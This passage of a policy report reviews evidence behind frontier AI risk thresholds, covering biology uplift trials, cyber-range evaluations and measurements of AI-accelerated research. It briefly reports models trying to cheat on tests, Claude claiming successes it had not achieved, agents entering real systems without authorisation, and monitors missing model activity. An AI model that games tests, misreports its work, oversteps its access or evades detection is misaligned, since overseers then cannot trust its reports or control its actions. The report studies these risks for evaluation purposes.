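The easiest way to test what a model adds is to ask it difficult questions and compare its answers with those of specialists. Luca Righetti, a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial described below, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until then, a poor score was somewhat reassuring, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to replace them. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out the danger. They can't confirm it either, because answering a question about an experiment is different from helping a beginner complete one.

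*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology on computer-based tasks, not laboratory work. They worked for up to 13 hours, some with several leading models and others with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on several sets of questions, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were evidently not getting everything they could out of the models, so a more skilful user might gain more.

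Other researchers have asked people to write an attack plan and had specialists grade it. Early studies mostly found that language models gave no significant help. Gupta and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gave some of its 15 teams a language model as well as the internet. The graders found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These studies are now out of date, since RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023.

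Anthropic got a different result with newer models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using the internet alone or a Claude model without its usual protections. *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Último Segundo, reports that people with the Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes. Gupta and colleagues give the ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic then released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

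That was a reasonable precaution, but the result is weak evidence of the effect's size. Each group had only eight to ten people, so one unusually good or bad plan could shift the ratio considerably. A real attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence, which a two-day writing exercise does not test.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with every known AI tool blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants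 worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

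Other measures favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

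Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

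A developer could not use these results to say that a model of that generation was either dangerous or safe. The interval comfortably includes no effect, but the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. It is also unclear from any of the thresholds above whether a doubling would count as "significant help".

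The trial could also mislead in either direction. The researchers made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and not asking anyone to combine the stages. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study between sessions, and in 40 per cent of cases never showed the models a picture of what had gone wrong. Righetti concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

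### Was it the hands or the advice?

Many people took the result to confirm that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a text. If that is the main obstacle, better chatbots will not help novices much, and the reassuring result should continue to hold.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on this. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one core task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and the models had often given bad advice. If the 12 successes came from those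 29, the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41 per cent, about twice what it had seemed.

The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well with correct advice. The finding still affects how long anyone can rely on the trial, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since five novices completed the core tasks without any AI.

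The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with newer models, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The two smaller laboratory trials that Gupta and colleagues list, with eight and ten participants, date from 2025. According to METR's post, the large trial cost $1.9 million, and the main difficulty is finding people who can run one. Timing is also a problem, since four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use at each release. That would work only if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a trial, so it would not work for models that people can download and keep.

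### From uplift to risk

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what it would imply if the repeat trial found a large uplift. Before the results of the Hong trial came out, the median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent.

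The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent among those who answered again after learning the results. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, they put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. That seems plausible, because many outbreaks would not involve a novice using AI, and many novices would fail for reasons unrelated to skill.

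However, the forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The Heron example used a single figure for biological risk, but a real developer would also have a wide range. The forecasts moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers, so evidence of this kind can reduce the disagreement.

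### A fixed rule for "material" uplift

A developer still has to decide how large a difference should count. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, proposed a threshold exceedance framework for making that decision before the experiment begins. It specifies who may take part, which stages of an attack the plans must cover and what statistical result counts as material uplift. The researchers then applied it to all four CBRN weapon types, with 527 participants and one unreleased model.

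The participants were non-experts with a little relevant education, though the nuclear part required none. One group wrote a plan using only the internet, a second wrote one with the model, and a third wrote one without the model and revised it with the model on another day. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists scored each stage for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether the plan's author had used the model.

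The model counts as giving material uplift only if it improves at least one of these scores by at least a tenth of the scale (ten points on a scale from 0 to 100). The improvement must also be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after the researchers correct for the large number of scores they compare. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones.

This is better than comparing averages and calling the difference "meaningful". A developer that has fixed the rule in advance cannot relax it for a result it likes, and the size requirement prevents a large study from raising an alarm over a trivial effect. But the size requirement works less well for rare outcomes. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1 to 9 per cent, the increase of eight points would fall short of the required ten, even though the danger had grown ninefold. The correction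 for multiple comparisons also reduces false alarms but misses some real effects. When the stakes are this high, a developer might reasonably prefer to accept more false alarms and miss fewer real effects.

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, although specialists rated some of the model-assisted work in all four domains as equal to expert instruction, from 19 per cent in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Expert-level answers are therefore not proof of uplift. The developers then changed the model's training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

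The framework also checks whether the plans are reliable enough to worry about, by comparing the specialists' estimates of success with the attack record. The small numbers are a problem here too. The bar for delivering a weapon is 55 per cent for chemical plots but only 7 per cent for radiological ones, because so few radiological plotters have got that far. A model can therefore pass the bar more easily where past attackers did worse. The specialists' estimates don't match history well either. They gave the chemical plans about an 11 per cent chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause them. In the database, only about one chemical release in twenty did. The scenario may explain some of this, since its target was a large public event, but nobody can carry out the plans to check.

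### Four kinds of weapon

The single label "CBRN" covers four different bodies of evidence, and a strong result for one of the weapons says little about the others.

Chemical weapons have the fullest record of attacks, but the most harm they could do is lower because chemicals do not spread from person to person. There is much less research on what AI adds to them. Gupta and colleagues found no scientific uplift for chemical plans, though the model they tested came close to the threshold in improving the practical side of plans people had already written.

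By contrast, there have been few recorded biological attacks and no recent catastrophe, but a contagious agent could in principle cause a pandemic. Researchers have sensibly concentrated their trials on biological weapons, but most of these trials concern novices and known threats. The evidence on experts and novel agents is far weaker, although they could cause the greatest harm. Righetti expects trials with experts and novel agents to be much harder to run, since expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol for assessing an attempt at something new.

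Radiological risk is the only one of the four categories in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, yet OpenAI has no binding threshold for radiological weapons and Anthropic's current table leaves them out. Both companies can argue that the harm is limited, since the worst case in the attack record had 50 casualties. OpenAI also argues that nobody can fully study these weapons outside a classified setting, but this argument is weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones, because Gupta and colleagues measured uplift in radiological planning and published the result. However, they used only one model and one scenario, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a threshold on it.

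Public evidence is scarcest for nuclear weapons. Participants in that part of the study planned how to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it abroad, not how to build a bomb, and the model gave them no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues cite 23 known cases in which someone stole or illicitly transferred high-threat nuclear material, 19 of which ended with its recovery. The number of unnoticed thefts is unknown. The need for fissile material is still the best reason to think that a chatbot adds little to nuclear risk, and it doesn't depend on any test of a model.

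### What "established" describes

Developers are right to call CBRN an established risk as far as the weapons themselves are concerned. Specialists know what these weapons do, which steps are difficult and what sort of people have tried to use them. How much AI adds to the risk is less well established. For novices and known biological agents, the best estimate comes from a single trial of models that are now more than a year old, and it ranges from slight hindrance to substantial help. There is hardly any estimate for experts and novel agents.

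Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project. People have made suspicious requests, however. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised an analysis by the New York Times. If so, they came from skilled users, whom the trials with novices exclude. The same article quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, who considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" but expects that models built for biology could change this.

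Better evidence may be coming. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab could pay for the Hong trial many times over. Repeating that trial with current models and some experienced biologists among the participants would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

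## How good is the evidence on cyber risk?

The only large laboratory trial of novices in biology cost $1.9 million, and the models it tested were out of date before anyone could repeat it. In cybersecurity, testers can have some leading models attempt a complete attack on a simulated network for under $100, and can repeat the test when the next model comes out. They therefore know much more about what models can do, but far less about how those models would perform against networks that people are actively defending.

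### What the thresholds require

OpenAI and Meta both call their two upper levels "High" and "Critical", but define them differently. OpenAI bases each level on how well the model can hack, while Meta considers how much the model would contribute to a set of threat scenarios.

| Level | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks: the model can run a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets", or can find and exploit useful flaws, without a person doing the work | Releasing the model "could substantially contribute" to any of the threat scenarios |
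| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment |

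Meta has three cyber scenarios. In the first, attackers break into an organisation whose security is typical for its kind, much more cheaply or quickly than they could without frontier AI. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. The third is fraud on a huge scale. Each must lead to large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss".

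A model moves from High to Critical under OpenAI's definitions by becoming better at hacking, whereas under Meta's it could improve a great deal and stay at High, as long as Meta can still make its release safe. A tester can check Meta's criterion of a month of expert work, but Meta puts no figure on a "significant" loss. OpenAI uses the word "hardened" at both levels without defining it.

### Why hacking is easier to test

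Analysts have records of far more cyberattacks than the 89 biological plots in the previous section. Victims, insurers and police also estimate many of the losses. The records have gaps, because some victims pay ransoms without reporting them and nobody knows what a stolen design is worth, but analysts can still tell roughly how common incidents of different sizes are.

Cyber capabilities are also simpler to test than biological ones. Researchers can have a model attack a simulated network, which involves the same work as a real attack but harms no one. In biology, they have to replace the dangerous steps with harmless stand-ins, then argue about how much the results prove. Success in cyber tests is also easy to recognise. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to retrieve a string of characters that testers have hidden inside a system.

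Even a clear pass needs checking, because the model may have cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of a test. AISI staff therefore review transcripts before publishing capability results.

### The 32-step network

AISI has built several ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

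Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

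In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them finished the range in 6 and 7 of ten attempts. AISI had listed no newer range result by late October.

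Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate of 7 to 65 per cent, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a rate of 26 to 88 per cent. The improvement in Mythos Preview's score on this range between April and May could therefore be due to chance. The overall progress is much clearer, because no model had finished the range before April.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Against a real company, however, the first failure might alert someone who then shuts the attacker out.

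### How fast are models improving?

AISI measures progress with a larger set of short tasks, each testing a particular skill. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

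Other groups agree on the direction but not the speed. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, though it measured the tasks that models complete half the time. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* covers Mythos and GPT-5.5 and concludes that capabilities "remain on trend". That should not reassure developers much, because whether a new model is on trend depends a lot on which trend the analyst chose.

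The time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't show where the model's limit lies.

The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI's trend uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens (small units of text that a model reads or writes) per task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper with the higher limit. No model completed The Last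 Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

An attacker can spend more than the tester did, so a developer that tests on a small budget may place a model below a threshold that a well-funded user could get it to cross. OpenAI's framework for regulators partly allows for this by treating a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Tests on real software

A cyber range contains flaws planted by its builders. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, worked with OpenAI on a harder test, in which the model gets a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has placed at its Critical level, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

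| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile device. It also found one in a common browser, but the testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so the flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control in ordinary use. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and projects responsible.

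These results are fairly direct evidence for the part of OpenAI's High threshold about finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It is less clear what they mean for the Critical threshold, since Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so ratings based on what people expect to be difficult don't always predict how well a model will do.

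### Recorded misuse

People have already used models in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, this was the first documented large-scale campaign of its kind, and the group automated 80 to 90 per cent of its operations. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved.

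Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. The two cases raise different concerns. A state agency already has trained hackers, so Claude may mainly have saved it time and staff. The criminal apparently did the work of a whole team, which is closer to what OpenAI means by removing bottlenecks.

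Neither case shows how much damage Claude added. The share of work a model automates does not measure uplift, because the same people might have carried out the same attack more slowly without it. To measure marginal risk, an analyst would need to know which victims would have escaped without the model. Both cases also come from a company that could monitor use of its own service. If attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer has no such record, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

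Still, this is better evidence of misuse than exists for biology, where people have made suspicious requests but nobody has publicly documented an attack that a frontier model helped to carry out. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report identifies cybersecurity as the domain with the strongest evidence of real-world harm from AI. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without authorisation, so they belong with the evidence on autonomy.)

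### Live defenders

AISI says its ranges are easier to attack than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The Last Ones also has a deliberate route from start to finish, which a real network may not have. AISI concludes that a model able to finish can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. Many businesses probably have networks like that, but the results are little evidence of what a model could do against a bank or a power grid with a full-time security team.

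The missing defenders also matter for the thresholds. As an example of an ability that would enable a serious break-in, Meta gives running a whole campaign in a hardened company network "without triggering detections". A range that ignores alarms can't test for this ability. OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets" presumably have some defences too.

There is a little evidence on whether defenders would notice attacks by AI models. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at tasks that involve evading defences, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra had improved greatly at finding flaws. This suggests that models can get better at hacking without getting better at avoiding detection. But when AISI had models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. AISI also had a more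 advanced system in place, and the basic system's result is a poor guide to how a well-defended network would perform, but many small companies have nothing better than a basic system.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In the exercise on AISI's platform, every model found problems worth fixing. If defenders get a new model first and use it well, they can fix flaws before attackers find them. The model could then make people safer despite a very high score on a hacking test, a possibility that a capability threshold doesn't reflect.

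However, after a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix and every user has to install it. An attacker needs only one valuable target that hasn't installed it. Hospitals and factories often spend years running equipment that they can't easily take offline to update.

Defenders also have limited time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

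A developer's safeguards on a closed model therefore mostly delay others from getting the ability, rather than prevent it permanently. A few months could be very valuable if defenders use them to fix the most serious flaws. AISI's estimate dates from July and does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview or Astra, so a delay of seven months is not guaranteed.

None of these tests measures the balance between attackers and defenders. An analyst could learn more from how quickly organisations fix newly found flaws, how many intrusions they stop, and whether total losses rise after a capable model becomes available. A rise in losses would still be hard to interpret, because losses also change with the number of criminals, the price of cryptocurrency and what insurers are willing to pay.

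### From many small losses to one huge loss

The largest gap in the evidence is between recorded incidents and the disasters that the frameworks are meant to prevent. The NotPetya malware of 2017, usually considered the costliest cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage, far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Analysts therefore have to extrapolate from smaller events, as they do in biology, although in cyber they have many more such events to work from.

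The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 100 incidents a year each cost more than $10 million and that losses follow a power law, a pattern in which the number of incidents falls by the same factor each time the loss grows tenfold. The number of incidents a year that cost more than x dollars is then:

100 × ($10 million ÷ x)^α

The exponent, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, incidents above a given loss become ten times rarer each time that loss grows tenfold. If α is 1.5, they become about 32 times rarer.

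| Loss greater than | Exponent of 1 | Exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 a year | 100 a year |
| $100 million | 10 a year | About 3 a year |
| $1 billion | 1 a year | 1 in 10 years |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

The two exponents give the same number of incidents above $10 million. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10 for incidents above $1 billion, the threshold OpenAI uses in its framework for regulators, and by a factor of 100 for incidents above $100 billion.

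With this many incidents, an analyst could estimate the exponent fairly well from a year or two of good data. But nobody knows whether the pattern continues as far as $100 billion, because the record contains no events of that size. Losses might level off because attackers can't damage that many systems at once, or the largest losses might be more common than the formula predicts because so many companies depend on the same software.

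AI could also change the figures in the table in two ways. If it lets criminals carry out twice as many of the usual attacks, every figure doubles, and insurers would soon notice. If it instead helps attackers cause the very largest losses, so that the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1, there are still 100 incidents a year above $10 million, but losses above $100 billion become 100 times more likely. OpenAI's High threshold similarly concerns a greater volume of existing attacks, while its Critical threshold concerns new kinds of threat. The incident record gives good warning of a rise in the volume of attacks, but not of new kinds.

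### Models that put a number on the risk

A few researchers have tried to use test scores to estimate expected harm. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one of the most detailed attempts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in December 2025. Its nine risk models break attacks down into steps. For each model, the researchers estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does.

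The inputs are largely judgements. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, looked at scores on two public cyber benchmarks and estimated how a model with such a score would change each factor. A simulation then combined their estimated ranges. The results suggest that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets.

This is a sensible way to organise the problem because it makes people write down assumptions that a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" leaves unstated. But errors in the four estimates multiply, so if each could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that Mythos completed every task in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. A better model could not score higher, so Cybench would give the experts no new reason to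 raise their estimates.

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence and its cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates". The published descriptions of the tiers contain no figures, so outsiders can't compare OpenAI's estimates with SaferAI's or with what later happens.

Publishing forecasts would be more useful in cyber than in any other domain. If a developer predicted how many incidents above $10 million would occur next year with its model available, insurers' records could show within a year or two whether the prediction was reasonable. A developer that predicted ordinary incidents badly would deserve little trust about catastrophes. Accurate predictions would justify somewhat more trust, but the developer would still be guessing about losses larger than any attacker has yet caused.

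## How good is the evidence on autonomy risk?

A developer can check a forecast of ransomware losses against insurers' records, but no such records exist for AI models that act against their developers' wishes. Until the summer of 2026, the evidence on autonomy was almost entirely laboratory tests and arguments about what the results meant. Several developers have since disclosed that their own agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) got into real computer systems without authorisation. Those incidents are valuable evidence, but they cover only a few months.

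"Autonomy" also covers four risks that call for different evidence:

| Risk | Developer | Wording | What a tester would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | AI "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | How fast models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI |
| Self-replication | OpenAI | Can "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources" and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Whether the model can complete every step, and whether it would try |
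| Sabotage by a model in use | OpenAI | "Ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards, for example by planting flaws in their code | How the model behaves when nothing suggests that anyone is watching |
| Loss of control | OpenAI | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Whether oversight would fail, and what would happen next |

Only some of these definitions depend on what the model tends to do. OpenAI counts replication whether or not someone tells the model to copy itself, but a model meets the definition for undermining safeguards only if it is both able and inclined to do so. The research threshold concerns only the pace of progress, so a developer can assess it without knowing the model's inclinations. That is probably why automated research has the most evidence of the four.

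### How much acceleration is too much?

OpenAI's second threshold for self-improvement, Critical, is above the level of an engineering assistant for every researcher. A model reaches it when it can fully automate AI research. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

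The late sign is easier to verify, but if OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold pace, its models would meanwhile make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate. By then OpenAI could already have lost track of new risks, which the threshold is meant to prevent. The early sign avoids this delay, but OpenAI doesn't specify a test for a "superhuman" research scientist.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic described this as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April, it clarified that it meant the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, after some readers had taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity.

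AI can speed up researchers' own work far more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose researchers spend 60 per cent of a project's time on work that AI makes twelve times as fast, and the other 40 per cent waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. The project would then take 0.40 + (0.60 ÷ 12) = 0.45 of its original time. The researchers could truthfully report being twelve times as productive at their own work, but the whole project would go only 2.2 times as fast.

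### Is AI research accelerating?

Anthropic's evidence was weak at first. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

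Better measurements followed. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document in which Anthropic reports the model's test results) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

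The estimate depends heavily on the method, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. The published figures include:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
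| METR, including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

METR treats the staff estimates, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the figure had doubled in a few months. The polls may well reflect a real change in how people work, but as the training-run example illustrates, they don't measure what Anthropic's threshold describes.

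METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The difference between that and a doubling is well within the margin of error.

The true figure may be lower. Anthropic's index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

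Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but because of the redactions, the public case rests on METR's judgement. METR has at least shown that it will reject Anthropic's arguments in public.

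### Anthropic's November finding

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, though it called its own assessment uncertain.

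The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company. They show that this threshold is poorly suited to a procedure that tests one model at a time. A developer can give a model a biology test before releasing it, but the pace of research depends on many models, thousands of decisions and the supply of computer chips, so nobody can determine it from one model's test scores.

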